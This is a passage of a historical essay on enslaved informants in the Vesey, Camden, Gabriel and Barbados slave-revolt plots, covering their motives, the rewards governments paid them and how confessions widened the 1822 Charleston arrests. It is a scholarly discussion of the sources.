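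He also records a man named Tony arguing for silence. An official had persuaded one of the men chained at the stake to confess how far the plot extended. As the man was about to speak, Tony, chained next to him, nudged him and asked whether enough of their countrymen had died already, or whether he meant to kill them all. The man said nothing more. The pamphleteer had no sympathy for Tony and no obvious reason to give him such a good argument, so this exchange is probably closer to what was actually said than Anna's remark about her owners.

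### Peter Prioleau and his friend's advice

Peter Prioleau, a cook, made the first report in Charleston. The South Carolina Encyclopedia entry *Vesey, Denmark* dates his conversation with William Paul to 22 May 1822. Hamilton, who led the inquiry, puts it on the Saturday before Thursday 30 May, which would be 25 May, and his date is the better one.

In his statement to the city council, as Hamilton printed it, Prioleau said he had finished his business at the market and walked down to the wharf below it. He was looking at a small ship with an odd flag when Paul came up and remarked on the flag. After some small talk, Paul asked whether he knew that something serious was about to happen. Paul said that many people were determined to throw off their bondage, and that he could take Prioleau to a man who kept a list of names. Spady adds that Prioleau had let slip a remark about Haiti, where slaves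 had overthrown their masters, and that Paul took him for a sympathiser. The historian James Broomall (2026), in *Book Review*, describes Prioleau as having no previous connection to the movement. Paul had told a near stranger, a mistake that Gabriel's recruiters tried to avoid.

Prioleau told the council that he was satisfied with his condition and grateful to his master. He also said that he had left at once because Paul might later get into trouble, and if anyone had seen them talking in so public a place, "I might be suspected and thrown into difficulty". Any slave would have been wise to express gratitude in front of the city's officials, but the worry about being seen did him less credit in their eyes, which makes it more believable. He still felt uneasy about keeping the secret, so he asked a free man of colour what to do, and this friend urged him to tell immediately.

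In Hamilton's main text, Prioleau consults his friend before he tells the family. In a postscript added while the book was printing, Hamilton reported that Prioleau had told his owner's young son first, and that the friend had only advised him to tell the mistress as well, because the son was a youth. Hamilton was pleased to make the correction because it placed the informant's fidelity "on much higher ground". The correction may be right, since the friend confirmed it even though it reduced his own role. But Hamilton clearly wanted fidelity to be the motive, and that was less convincing if Prioleau had needed another black man's advice before speaking.

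Spady has since offered a different explanation. According to Civil War Monitor's review of his book *Take Freedom* (2026), he argues that Prioleau told in the hope of protecting black Charlestonians from white violence. This is plausible. Prioleau's statement doesn't mention this motive, but that proves little, because admitting it to the city council would have been unwise. Still, Spady's explanation is an inference, whereas Hamilton records that Prioleau feared for himself.

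### George Wilson and Joe LaRoche

For two weeks the city had only Prioleau's word and what its officers could get out of Paul, and by mid-June Hamilton was beginning to doubt Paul. On Friday 14 June, two days before the planned rising, George Wilson told his master what Rolla Bennett had told him. Bennett and Joe LaRoche, who had kept the secret for about three months, both belonged to the Methodist class that Wilson led.

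Spady, working from manuscript copies of the trial record, argues that Wilson told because he feared for his friends and his own soul. Wilson believed that taking part would be a mortal sin and that keeping quiet would make him a party to the plan. He wept only when Bennett said he could not back out of something days away. Spady finds no sign that Wilson and LaRoche discussed punishment by whites as a reason to tell.

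In Hamilton's slightly different version, Wilson's master had heard that the rumoured plot led back to black members of the church in which Wilson was a class leader. He told Wilson this and pressed him to hide nothing, and Wilson answered the next day. If Hamilton is right, Wilson knew before he spoke that suspicion had reached his own congregation, which weakens Spady's argument that he had no special reason to fear jail. He was still a volunteer informant, but he was answering his master's question. Hamilton liked to show slaves coming forward out of loyalty, so he had little reason to invent the master's prompting. Wilson's religious fear and his need to protect himself could both have been real, and in June 1822 both would have given him reason to inform.

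LaRoche is more interesting because he wavered. Bennett had approached him and been refused, then raised the matter again later with more detail. LaRoche told the court that if the rebels had marched past his house, he would even have brought them his fishing line and grain, which were about all he owned. Spady doubts that he would have said the same of a few men marching to their deaths. LaRoche called Bennett his "bosom friend", though Bennett was now married to LaRoche's former wife, Amaretta. He seems to have been swayed by whichever friends were with him, first towards the rising and then, with Wilson, towards telling. Hamilton wrote that LaRoche was contrite and wanted to make amends. That may be true, but LaRoche had nearly joined a revolt and needed his judges to believe it.

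Spite was probably not LaRoche's reason. The lawyer defending Bennett called four witnesses to challenge LaRoche's credibility, and all four said they knew of no grudge between the two men.

LaRoche heard the news for both practical and affectionate reasons. The planners wanted recruits on Johns Island, where Amaretta's brother lived, and LaRoche knew the people there better than Bennett did. Visits to relatives also drew less attention from patrols if several people shared them. When one friend refused to join, Bennett, out of affection, urged him to leave town on the Sunday night so that he would not be harmed, and so revealed when the attack would come. Spady sees the same pattern in other plots, where organisers recruited or warned the people they cared about until the news reached someone who also had ties to whites.

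Wilson's report did not save his friend. The city hanged Rolla Bennett on 2 July.

### How well the explanations fit

Slaveholders usually attributed informing to loyalty, and informants' own words often seem to support this, but informants were speaking to people who could sell or whip them. Some did feel affection for particular white people. Spady finds enslaved Charlestonians who were appalled at the idea of killing families and children they served and knew well. But closeness to whites did not reliably predict who would tell. Bennett was a trusted servant in the governor's house. Hamilton wrote that Peter Poyas, whom the court hanged as a ringleader, had been treated kindly and had enjoyed his master's confidence to a remarkable degree. A magistrate complained to a group of condemned men that the most trusted servants had been the principal actors in the plot.

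For the same reason, the familiar contrast between loyal house servants and rebellious field hands explains less than it seems to. House servants appear often among informants, but some of this pattern probably reflects their access to white people rather than sympathy with them. Anna and Prioleau both worked in or around their owners' homes. A house servant could speak to an owner alone and was more likely to be believed, while a field hand with the same information might have to go through an overseer, as Barton's Daniel did in Virginia.

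Birthplace does not clearly separate those who told from those who didn't, either. One African people planned the Barbados plot, which may have left others with less stake in it, but the young man who first talked of telling came from that same people. The Charleston planners were a mixed group that included Monday Gell, a leading figure among the city's Igbo (a people from what is now Nigeria), and Gullah Jack, whom traders had brought from East Africa, as Spady told Charleston City Paper in *A new book argues Denmark Vesey was not the sole leader*. Two of the informants, Prioleau and Wilson, were of mixed race, and historians have sometimes treated that as significant, but two men are too few to support a general rule.

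Faith has the best support as a motive in Wilson's case, because he gave a religious reason and acted in keeping with it. But it can't explain informants in general. Bennett sat in the same class and cited the biblical exodus from Egypt when he confessed. Of three men who studied the Bible together, one planned a revolt, one thought revolt was a mortal sin, and one could have taken either side.

Enslaved people had good reason to fear that whites would retaliate against all of them for a revolt. The magistrate who sentenced the condemned men told them that the plot would probably have ended in "the destruction and extermination of *your race*". But informing brought reprisals too, so the same fear was also a reason to keep quiet, as Tony argued at the stake. People who wanted to protect their community could choose either course, depending on whether they thought the rising or the trials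 would kill more people. Spady's account of Prioleau is therefore hard to test. It requires Prioleau to have believed that his report would lead to fewer deaths than the revolt, and nothing he said shows what he expected.

Some informants left no known statement. In the early 1820s an enslaved man named Royal Perrin led whites to a camp of runaways near the Santee River in South Carolina that armed searchers had failed to find. He acted as a decoy to draw the runaways out, and the whites killed, captured or scattered them. Spady quotes the white petitioners who credited his "fidelity". Somebody had probably trusted Perrin with the camp's location, but why he gave it up is unknown.

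The rewards that authorities gave many informants, including Perrin, do not show why those people informed, though they make self-interest easy to allege. They show what whites valued, and they may have encouraged others to inform later. Spady accepts that the law gave enslaved people reasons to tell, including the possibility of freedom, but he gives more weight to the fears and attachments of daily life. The only condition Hamilton records in LaRoche's case is that officials keep his name secret.

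## What informants were paid

Barbados published the terms of its rewards for informants in advance. Virginia and South Carolina rewarded informants by special act only after they had exposed a plot.

### The Barbados act of 1692

On 27 October 1692, after officials claimed to have discovered a plot to massacre the white inhabitants, the Barbados assembly passed an act to encourage enslaved people who had stayed out of it to report future plots. The University of New Brunswick's collection Slavery and Freedom Laws has the full text, a single long clause that sets out the process from the first accusation to the final payment. The preamble gives only the general aim, so the purpose of each step must be inferred.

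Under the offer, an enslaved person could report another for words "tending to Mutiny, Insurrection, or Rebellion", or for having gunpowder, shot, swords or lances beyond what the island allowed slaves for guard duty and other public service. A search could confirm a report of weapons, but a report of words could be confirmed only if someone else had heard them. The informant had to go "forthwith" to any justice of the peace, so they did not first have to tell an owner, who might not believe the story or might prefer to hush it up.

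The justice then had to call in the next nearest justice. Together they arrested the accused and questioned the accused and the informant "face to face". This gave the accused a chance to answer and let the justices compare the two accounts. It also revealed who had informed, usually within days, and the act did not provide for keeping an informant's name secret. If the justices believed the accusation, they held the accused and told the governor, who appointed field officers, the senior officers of the militia, to try them under the island's general slave code.

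If the field officers sentenced the accused to death, they valued the condemned person within the slave code's limit on compensation, and the informant at "full value and worth", even if that was above the limit. The governor ordered the treasurer to pay the informant's full value to the owner, and declared the informant free once the owner had the money. Without full payment, an owner would have lost money when a servant was freed for being loyal, and would have had good reason to discourage reports.

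The limit on compensation for executed slaves may also have protected some of the accused, because an owner who stood to lose money by an execution had a reason to defend a slave he thought innocent. Lockley makes this point about South Carolina, which also paid owners less than the market value of the people it executed.

The freed informant had to leave the island. The treasurer paid for passage to any place the informant chose. This kept the island from gaining another free black resident and put the informant beyond the reach of the condemned person's friends. Under the act, an informant who would "rather stay here with his Master, Mistress or Family, and not be free" received forty shillings (£2) "to his or her own use", which presumably meant that the owner could not claim the money. The island probably did not have to pay the owner for an informant who stayed, though the act's wording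 is unclear on this.

The last provision set a penalty, short of death or the loss of a limb, for an informant who could not "make good" an accusation.

### South Carolina's first public manumissions

South Carolina used public manumission, in which the government bought an enslaved person's freedom from the owner, to reward soldiers and pilots long before it rewarded informants. Butler (2020), a historian, searched the colony's and state's legislative journals and found that the legislature freed ten people this way, on seven occasions between 1708 and 1822. Only two of them, Peter Prioleau and George Wilson, had reported a plot by other enslaved people.

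The practice grew out of the fear of invasion. A law of 1703 promised freedom to any slave who killed or captured an enemy during an invasion, if a white person could prove it. Three local landholders would set the slave's price, and the public would pay it to the owner. The legislature renewed the offer until 1713, but when it armed slaves again in 1720 it promised only £10. The colony had become majority black by then, which may explain the change, though Butler does not say so.

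The South Carolina legislature freed an enslaved man named July in 1740 for fighting rebels, not for informing, though he often appears in lists of rewarded loyalty. During the Stono revolt of September 1739, in which dozens of enslaved people took up arms south-west of Charleston, he fought the rebels several times, killed one and helped to save the family of his owner, Thomas Elliott. Planters valued July at £1,000 in South Carolina currency, about £143 sterling, and the legislature included that sum in the annual tax bill to compensate Elliott. July also received a suit of clothes, a shirt, a hat, stockings and shoes. The legislature gave clothing and cash to at least thirty other enslaved people and nineteen free Indians.

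Two later cases introduced terms that mattered for informants. In 1750 the legislature paid £500 for Caesar, an old man who had a remedy for rattlesnake bites, and gave him £100 a year for life in exchange for the recipe. It would later give informants similar pensions. In the other case, a man named Antigua spied on the British army for the Americans during the War of Independence. Governor John Rutledge freed him in 1781 and then asked him to slip into occupied Charleston. Antigua asked for more, and Rutledge promised to free Antigua's wife, Hagar, and their child. The British caught Antigua, but the legislature kept the promise in 1783. Antigua could bargain because Rutledge wanted him to take a further risk, while an informant who had already told everything had much less to bargain with.

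Owners could also wait years for promised compensation. The legislature did not vote the money for the heirs of Antigua's former owner until 1788.

### What Virginia paid in 1800 and 1801

Virginia's legislature rewarded Pharoah and Tom on 14 January 1801, less than five months after they told Mosby Sheppard about Gabriel's plan. In *An ACT to purchase Pharoah and Tom* (Encyclopedia Virginia, 2020), the legislature declared that "sound policy dictates, that rewards should be held out" to people who had done the country essential service. It asked the governor to buy Pharoah from Philip Sheppard and Tom from Elizabeth Sheppard, and to set both men free.

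The act set no price. It required only that the money come from the treasury, which left the governor to agree a sum with the owners. The best guide to that sum is the value the local court put on the condemned men. A list in Encyclopedia Virginia's *Enslaved People Sentenced to Death* puts Jack Ditcher, one of Gabriel's chief associates, at $400. The state may have paid more for Pharoah and Tom, since their owners could bargain, unlike the owners of condemned men.

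Virginia's treasury paid slaveholders for the condemned conspirators it bought as well as for the informants. Enduring Connections' *Record #76 from Laws and Legislation Related to Slavery and Free Blacks* summarises an 1801 law that let the governor buy slaves condemned for conspiracy and transport them instead of hanging them. Owners received the same compensation as for an execution.

The state could offer people already implicated in the plot a pardon, which was worth more to them than money. Besides the $300 reward for Gabriel, the governor's proclamation promised a full pardon to up to five accomplices who seized him and handed him over, according to a newspaper notice that Executed Today reprints. Pardons cost the treasury nothing and saved it the compensation due for an execution. They also gave any fugitives travelling with Gabriel a reason to distrust one another. Billy, the sailor,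 eventually gave him away and apparently received only a sixth of the money.

That episode shows a weakness in rewards that officials could change afterwards, since an enslaved person had no practical way to make a governor pay what he had advertised. The Barbados act gave informants more protection because it named the official who had to pay and the steps that led to payment, though they still depended on the field officers' verdict.

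Governments mostly needed rewards to get the first report, since they could use fear once they had prisoners. In December 1843 a Cuban planter, Esteban Santa Cruz de Oviedo, claimed to have uncovered a conspiracy among slaves in the sugar districts. The authorities tortured suspects, executed men who had supposedly confessed and then widened the inquiry, according to *La Escalera, Conspiracy of*.

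### Scipio, Peter Prioleau and George Wilson

South Carolina paid Scipio for his report and for his two weeks among the Camden plotters. Governor David Williams told the legislature in November 1816 that "short of his freedom, his reward will not be ample". The state paid his owner, James Chestnut, $1,100 and gave Scipio $50 a year, so Scipio would have needed 22 years to collect as much as Chestnut received at once. Scipio was secretly free but continued to live on the Chestnut plantation.

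Six years later the legislature gave Peter Prioleau and George Wilson the same terms, freedom and $50 a year for life. Lockley treats Camden as the precedent, which is persuasive because several of the men who dealt with the Charleston plot had sat in the legislature in 1816. The act, dated 21 December 1822, was "for the Remuneration of Peter, of George, Pencil, and of --- Scott", with a blank where Scott's first name should be. Butler counts only Peter and George among those the state freed, so Pencil and Scott presumably received something else. The title does not mention Joe LaRoche, who came forward with Wilson but had nearly joined the revolt.

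Peter, who took the surname Desverney, lived until 1860 and George until 1848. If the state paid their pensions every year, Peter collected about $1,900 and George about $1,300.

| Date | Place | Person | Payment to the owner | Payment to the person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1692 | Barbados | Anyone whose report led to a death sentence | Full value | Freedom and passage off the island, or 40 shillings and continued slavery | Slavery and Freedom Laws |
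| 1740 | South Carolina | July, for fighting rebels | £1,000 local currency | Freedom and clothing | Butler |
| 1801 | Virginia | Pharoah and Tom | A price the act does not name | Freedom | Encyclopedia Virginia |
| 1816 | South Carolina | Scipio | $1,100 | Secret freedom and $50 a year | Lockley |
| 1822 | South Carolina | Peter Prioleau and George Wilson | A price Butler does not give | Freedom and $50 a year each for life | Butler |

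### Open and secret rewards

After the Stono revolt, William Bull, South Carolina's acting governor, told the legislature in November 1739 that rewarding loyal slaves "in a public manner" might "encourage many others to follow such examples". Virginia's preamble of 1801 rests on the same idea.

When Scipio told Chestnut about the plot, he asked him never to reveal his name, because he did not want to leave the country and "he knew the negroes would not let him live here". The Barbados terms would have suited him badly, since they would have exposed him and then offered him a choice between exile and staying a slave among people who knew he had informed.

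The authorities at Camden kept hiding Scipio's role as an informant after his sham arrest. The court called him to testify in only three of its ten trials, the same number as Isaac, whom it hanged. A prisoner who saw Scipio testify could have taken him for another frightened man trying to save himself. His survival did not make him stand out either, because about ten other prisoners were not hanged.

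Officials still advertised the reward. Governor Williams's message, which Charleston's *City Gazette* printed that December, described the informant as "a favorite and confidential slave" and asked the legislature to free him. Literate enslaved people could have read there that informing might bring freedom, without learning who the informant was. But the secrecy was incomplete. A New York newspaper had printed a letter from Camden in July that reported the informant's plea for secrecy, and many white people in the district must have known who he was.

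Secrecy also reduced what Scipio gained. He had a pension, and Chestnut could no longer legally sell him. But Scipio could hardly move away or set up in business without inviting questions about how he had become free. If Chestnut died, Scipio would have needed an heir or an official to confirm that he was free.

Butler's list of public manumissions does not include him. The secret may have been kept out of the archives, but the omission could equally be an oversight, since Butler warns that he has probably missed some cases. Lockley's evidence for the payments comes from an older study of how South Carolina policed its slaves.

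Informants whom governments rewarded openly do not seem to have met the fate Scipio feared. Peter and George went on living and working in Charleston for decades. Pharoah was more exposed than they were, because he had testified by name at the trial of Gabriel's brother Solomon, according to a record from the Virginia Center for Digital History. He was still in the Richmond area in 1810, working as a farm hand and overseer of slaves, according to Schwarz (1987), in *Emancipators, Protectors, and Anomalies*. Three survivors are too few to show that Scipio was wrong, especially since he lived in a country district, where the families of six hanged men would have been close neighbours. Informants who were safe from attack may still have been shunned. Butler points out that nobody knows what other black Carolinians thought of the people who received these rewards.

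### Freedom as a form of payment

Freedom was probably the most attractive thing a government could offer, but it added to the free black population, which slaveholders distrusted. Barbados therefore sent freed informants away. South Carolina let Peter and George stay, even though Denmark Vesey had been a free black man.

Virginia tightened its emancipation laws after it freed Pharoah and Tom. Anyone freed from 1806 on had to leave the state within twelve months or risk being re-enslaved and sold for the benefit of the poor, Schwarz reports. Officials enforced this unevenly, and later laws let freed people ask for permission to stay. An informant whom the state freed after 1806 would still have needed an exemption, or the reward would have brought exile, as it did on Barbados. In 1851 Virginia's new constitution provided that the legislature "shall not emancipate any slave", which on its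 face ruled out another act like the one for Pharoah and Tom.

Pharoah himself ran into the limits of his reward, because the state had freed him but not his son, also named Pharoah, who belonged to a man in Albemarle County. Mosby Sheppard bought the son in order to give him to his father, who received the deed in December 1810 and soon freed him. For a time, then, the informant was his own son's legal owner. Once free, the son came under the 1806 law. Schwarz cites a petition that the father sent to the legislature that same month, presumably so that the young man could remain. (Schwarz also says that Mosby Sheppard had owned the elder Pharoah. The act of 1801 and the trial record both name Philip Sheppard, and they are better evidence.)

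Few people gained freedom this way. Virginia had more than 55,000 free black residents in 1830, and the act of 1801 had added two. South Carolina's legislature freed ten people in more than a century by Butler's count, or eleven with Scipio. If lawmakers hesitated to reward informants with freedom, concern about the size of the free black population was not a good reason. A standing offer like the one in Barbados was riskier because it set no limit on how many people could claim it.

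### Paying for accusations

A reward for exposing plots also gives people a reason to invent them. The Barbados assembly tried to deal with this by punishing informants who could not prove their accusations. But the accusations that failed to convince the court were not necessarily the false ones.

Let q be the chance that the court believes an accusation and passes a death sentence, F the value of freedom to the informant, and P the cost of the punishment if the accusation fails. Leaving aside every other motive, informing pays when

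q × F > (1 − q) × P

Suppose that F is 100 and P is 50. Informing is then worthwhile if q is above one third. A woman who truthfully reports a conversation that nobody else heard might have only a 20% chance of being believed, so her expected return is 20 − 40 = −20, and she is better off keeping quiet. A man who makes up a plot and has a friend ready to swear to it might have a 50% chance, for an expected return of 50 − 25 = 25. These figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them. A heavier punishment would discourage the liar but also silence more honest witnesses who had no one to back them up.

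The face-to-face hearing was a better safeguard because it tested the story itself, but its value depended on the justices. Whites who already expected a revolt might take a slave's denial as further proof of guilt. The requirement to report at once probably also helped a little, by giving informants less time to rehearse a story.

Virginia and South Carolina ran less risk of paying for false reports because they decided on rewards after the trials. No reward had been published when Pharoah and Tom went to Sheppard. However, potential informants could learn from each payment what to expect. By 1822 Charleston newspapers had reported the governor's request that the state free an informant, and after December 1822 the terms were public law. There is no evidence that Prioleau or Wilson knew what Scipio had received.

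The Barbados act was also flawed because it gave informants a reason to want the accused condemned to death. As worded, it provided for an informant's freedom only after the field officers had passed a death sentence, so an informant whose evidence led to a lesser punishment had no clear claim to anything. South Carolina did not tie Scipio's reward to any one man's fate. His testimony was the only evidence on which the Camden court convicted Stephen, the one defendant who produced his own witness. The court pardoned Stephen on the gallows, after all the ceremonies of an execution. Lockley gives no reason for the pardon, but Scipio still received his freedom that winter. Under the Barbados act, an informant who had accused only Stephen would probably have received nothing.

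## From a single report to mass arrests

When the enslaved men Scipio, Peter Prioleau and George Wilson first came forward, each gave officials only his word, the names of one or two suspects and at best a date. To build a prosecution, officials checked the report, sometimes sent the informant back to learn more, arrested the suspects and tried to question them separately. They spared some prisoners who testified against the rest and hanged others in public. At Camden in 1816 officials knew whom to arrest before they acted, but in Charleston in 1822 they made their first arrests within hours and had to get most of the other names from prisoners.

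### Camden in 1816

When Scipio reported the plot in mid-June, his owner, James Chestnut, an aide to the governor, sent him back among the plotters instead of having them arrested. This was risky, since the plotters might have struck early or found Scipio out. But immediate arrests would have warned the others, and Scipio probably could not yet name them all.

On 1 July, white men seized all 17 suspects at once and took Scipio too, to hide that he was the informant. The next day the town council, led by its intendant, Abram Blanding, questioned everyone except Scipio. The *Camden Gazette* reported that the plotters had meant to set fire to the end of town farthest from the arsenal and take the weapons while whites fought the fire. Four of the six men later hanged told the council they had not heard of any rising, according to Lockley. The other two, Isaac and Spottswood, admitted only that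 people had talked to them about one.

Accounts conflict on how the whites treated the prisoners. Rachel Blanding, the intendant's sister-in-law, wrote on 4 July that the men lay stretched on their backs on the bare floor and could barely move their heads. Lockley thinks she may have been describing chains, or a form of torture meant to force confessions. Another resident, Francis Deliesseline, later recalled that the condemned men were surprised by their "mild and humane" treatment. Blanding's letter is better evidence, because she wrote it privately while the men were still in jail. Deliesseline's version appeared in 1822, in a book defending the Southern states against their critics.

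The trials began on 3 July, two days after the arrests. Under a 1740 law, two justices and up to five freeholders (local landowners) heard cases against slaves. One of Camden's freeholders was Joseph Brevard, who had recently left the state's Supreme Court after 14 years. The court heard the cases against Jack, Cameron, March and Isaac on the first day and gave its verdicts on the second. On the third day it sentenced the men, who were executed within hours.

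Each of the six men hanged attended his trial and heard at least three witnesses testify against him. Enslaved witnesses appeared for the prosecution in all ten trials. March testified against two other prisoners and Isaac against three, and Isaac and Spottswood testified against each other. Testifying saved none of the three, and there is no record that the court had offered them anything. Scipio's few appearances in court mattered less than his two weeks among the plotters, which had probably determined who was on trial.

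The court acquitted two men, and the authorities released seven without trial. The court convicted two others, Stephen and Big Frank, but did not hang them. It pardoned Stephen on the gallows. It convicted Big Frank after three enslaved and five white people had testified. Nine days later it heard five more witnesses, some in his favor, and sentenced him to a year's solitary confinement in irons unless his owner took him out of the United States.

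Lockley mentions no second wave of arrests in Camden. Abram Blanding told a judge in nearby Columbia that he had found no trace of a connection with other parts of the state, and the judge heard that the leaders had refused to implicate anyone. But Rachel Blanding thought they had tried to recruit "for a great distance round", and a Charleston newspaper warned that other plotters were probably still free. The prisoners' silence mattered less than it would in Charleston, because Camden's magistrates already had Scipio's information.

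### Checking the first report in Charleston

James Hamilton, Charleston's intendant, learned of Prioleau's report at about three in the afternoon on 30 May 1822. By five, Prioleau's owner had questioned him again, concluded that the man at the wharf belonged to the Paul household, and had all its male servants locked up. Prioleau picked out William Paul.

Hamilton explains that when the city council first questioned Paul, it did not tell him the accusation because it wanted him to confirm the time and place himself. After much evasion, he admitted being at the fish market and remarking on a ship's unusual flag, but denied the rest. By morning he had admitted the whole conversation and said that Mingo Harth, another enslaved man, had the list of members. The city then put him in solitary confinement in the workhouse, where owners routinely sent slaves to be beaten.

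Harth and Peter Poyas, whom Paul had also named, took the charge so lightly when arrested that the city's wardens let them go. The council employed black informants to watch them, but Hamilton reports no result. On about 8 June, after a week alone, Paul began to fear that the city would execute him without a trial. He then said that the plot was extensive, that its leader carried a charm against injury and that the rising would come on the second Sunday in June. That Sunday, 9 June, passed quietly. Ned Bennett, one of the governor's slaves, whom Paul had also named, came to Hamilton and offered to answer questions, which made Paul's story look even weaker.

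The early arrests also warned the others. Perault Strohecker, a prisoner who later testified for the prosecution, said that Monday Gell burned a list of 42 names when the arrests began. If he was right, the council lost what would have been its best evidence by making arrests before it knew whom to search.

Wilson's report on 14 June revived the inquiry. He named Rolla Bennett as a recruiter, gave the time of the rising as midnight on Sunday 16 June, and passed on the landing places and targets that Bennett had described to Joe LaRoche. Hamilton took the report as independent confirmation, since Wilson and Paul could not have agreed on a story. But Wilson had already heard the rumours from his owner, so the two accounts were not completely independent. Within hours, the militia's commanders met at Hamilton's house. Five companies guarded the city on the Sunday night, and no uprising took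 place.

The volunteer informants could not help much beyond this. In Hamilton's account, neither Prioleau nor Wilson mentioned Denmark Vesey, whom the court later treated as the leader, in his first report. Hamilton thought it remarkable that Vesey's guilt was still not fully clear on 27 June, after several witnesses had testified.

### The hearings of June

On 17 June the council formed a Committee of Vigilance and Safety from five of its members and assigned it four men from the city guard to search houses and make arrests. Within a day it had ten slaves in custody. The council also gave the magistrates a list of suitable freeholders, and the resulting seven-member court began hearing witnesses on 19 June. The court had no jury and allowed no appeal, and its judges also acted as prosecutors, according to *Denmark Vesey Trial*.

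Hamilton wrote that the court tried slaves only in the presence of an owner or his lawyer, and never condemned anyone on one witness's unsupported word. *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators*, by the historian Michael Johnson, compares such claims with the manuscript record of the hearings. The court's published report lists William Paul and LaRoche as witnesses at Vesey's trial, but they testified on 19 and 20 June, and the city did not arrest Vesey until the 22nd. About half of the published evidence against him was given when he could not have been in the room. The manuscript contains no word from Vesey, no verdict and no sign of a trial. A clerk wrote it up later and may have left things out, but the dates alone show that Vesey did not face all his accusers.

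Witnesses who had not been arrested gave more than half of the June testimony, nearly all of it in secret. Owners negotiated the terms. George Cross, who had been Vesey's lawyer only days earlier, would not let an enslaved man named Yorrick testify in early July until the court promised never to reveal Yorrick's name. Unlike Wilson, these witnesses were not true volunteers, because they admitted knowing about the plot and needed the court's protection.

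Their evidence led to six death sentences, and Vesey, Peter Poyas and four others were executed on 2 July. By Hamilton's account, the court discharged 13 other men in June. One was Abraham Poyas, who admitted writing the puzzling letter that the wardens had found in Peter's trunk. It included the words "Fear not, the Lord God that delivered Daniel is able to deliver us". The court thought the letter extremely suspicious but acquitted him because it had no other evidence against him.

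### Lives in exchange for names

By 9 July the investigation seemed nearly over. That day the court sentenced five more men to hang, including Gell and Charles Drayton, and left them together for half an hour while the workhouse prepared separate cells. Drayton was terrified and blamed Gell for drawing him in. Gell replied that they had got what they should have expected, and named accomplices Drayton had not known about. That night Drayton asked to see Hamilton.

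Hamilton visited Drayton at sunrise and, by his own account, told him he could promise nothing. Drayton talked anyway. Officials then put him back in a cell with Gell for 24 hours, using what Hamilton calls "some little stratagem" to keep Gell from suspecting why. This made Drayton a planted informant as well as a coerced witness. Gell confessed too when officials confronted him with what he had told Drayton. The city arrested Strohecker on 10 July, and he gave more names after his owner questioned him. Hamilton says the committee arrested more than sixty slaves within three or four days of these confessions.

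Officials rewarded this testimony in stages. At the court's request, the governor postponed the executions of Gell, Drayton and a third man, Harry Haig, by a week, and the authorities later granted another week. All three testified repeatedly in the meantime, and at the end of July the court changed their sentences to banishment. In a letter to the governor, its members explained that the men had given their information "under the impression that they would ultimately have their lives spared", and that killing them now would be almost treachery. Hamilton may have refused Drayton a promise, but the prisoners had understood that testifying could save their lives. The judges also wanted other slaves to learn that even their leaders would betray them to avoid death.

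Johnson's counts show how much the court came to rely on a few men. Arrested witnesses gave less than half of the testimony in June and 99 percent of it in July. Six of them gave more than 90 percent of the July testimony, and Gell, Drayton and Strohecker alone gave about three-quarters. When at least two of those three testified against a man, the court convicted him in 35 of 38 cases. It tried 49 men in July and clearly acquitted only two.

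The court also accepted weaker evidence than it had in June. It sentenced Dublin Morris to death after Strohecker said that Morris had told him of being recruited, and Drayton said that Morris had once mentioned hearing of the plot. The recorded testimony against Morris is two sentences long. The court later changed his death sentence to banishment.

A little cooperation did not reliably help a prisoner. By Johnson's counts, the city hanged six of the 23 prisoners who testified against others, about the same proportion as among the 108 who did not. The comparison understates how much testimony helped, because officials released many of the 108 for lack of evidence. The six men who gave most of the testimony in July all lived.

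### Governor Bennett's objections

Thomas Bennett owned four of the first ten slaves the committee arrested, and the court hanged three of the four on 2 July. He held back his criticism at first because he didn't want it to look self-interested. In November he told the legislature that the city council had usurped authority in organising the court. He also attacked the court for shutting out the public, promising witnesses secrecy and condemning men who had neither seen nor heard their accusers.

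Bennett argued that facing the accused can make a liar falter, and that public testimony sometimes brings out facts neither side intended to reveal. This mattered especially in a conspiracy case, where most of the evidence came from people acting out of "treachery or revenge, and the hope of immunity". He wrote that Drayton had based his claim to mercy on "the number of convictions he could make". He also said that the committee had recited facts to Strohecker until he agreed with them, a much worse method than the one the council had used on Paul.

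When the plot came to light, Bennett had suggested a separate court of investigation. Camden's town council had done something similar by questioning the prisoners before their trials. Lockley points out that Bennett, who knew that case well, objected mostly to Charleston's departures from Camden's procedure. The presiding magistrates, Lionel Kennedy and Thomas Parker, cited Camden as a precedent for secrecy. The Camden records do not show whether the public could attend, but they show that the accused heard the testimony.

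The law supported the court. Robert Hayne, the state's attorney general, advised Bennett on 3 July that Magna Carta and habeas corpus were "intended for freemen only". That reasoning hardly covered Vesey, who was free, though he was black and Hayne's advice began from the rights of a free white man. Hayne had commanded the troops guarding the city on 16 June, and in August he sat on the second court that tried alleged plotters.

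Legislators disliked Bennett's message so much that they voted 80 to 35 against publishing it (Paquette 2002, *Jacobins of the Lowcountry*). Paquette, who believes the plot was real, adds that no Charleston lawyer seems to have disputed the court's main findings, even though several had defended the accused. That is some evidence that the findings were correct, but not much evidence that the procedure was sound. Jacob Axson, whom Bennett had hired to defend his slaves, became a magistrate on the August court, so the lawyers were not all independent critics.

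### Why each confession produced more suspects

A magistrate who believed in a plot asked each confessing prisoner who else belonged to it. The prisoner had to give names to be useful, and he usually could, because a recruit knew who had approached him and whom he had met. Gell knew far more because men gathered at his shop, and he named 35 alleged conspirators in his first confession. Even short statements widened the search. In the College of Charleston's extracts, Edwin testified that Drayton had told him Gell and Vesey knew of the plot, which put three men under suspicion.

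Suppose that a share c of the people arrested go on to name others, and that each of them leads officials to m new suspects. Each arrest then leads on average to

c × m

further arrests. If the result is above 1, the number of arrests keeps growing, and if it is below 1 the process dies out. In Charleston 23 of 131 prisoners testified against others, so c was about 0.18. Each of them would have had to supply nearly six new suspects to keep the arrests going by this route alone. Most could not have done so, but a man like Gell could make up for several who named nobody.

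The value of m falls as witnesses repeat names that officials already have. Gell eventually wrote from memory a list of 42 men in what he called his company, and Hamilton reported that the city had arrested and dealt with every one. But m depends on what prisoners say, true or not, and a prisoner who has run out of real accomplices can still name an acquaintance. The number of arrests is therefore poor evidence of a plot's size.

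The historian Johnson explains the July surge differently. He argues that the judges needed more conspirators to prove a critic wrong. The critic was William Johnson, a justice of the United States Supreme Court and Bennett's brother-in-law, who had published a newspaper article on 21 June about an earlier scare in which a hasty court hanged an innocent man. The Charleston judges took it as an insult. The city made no arrests for three days after the June hearings, and started again on 2 July, soon after the court's supporters had defended it in print. Pride may have made the judges more willing to believe Drayton and Gell. But most of the July arrests followed the confessions, which would have led to many of them anyway.

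### How the arrests ended

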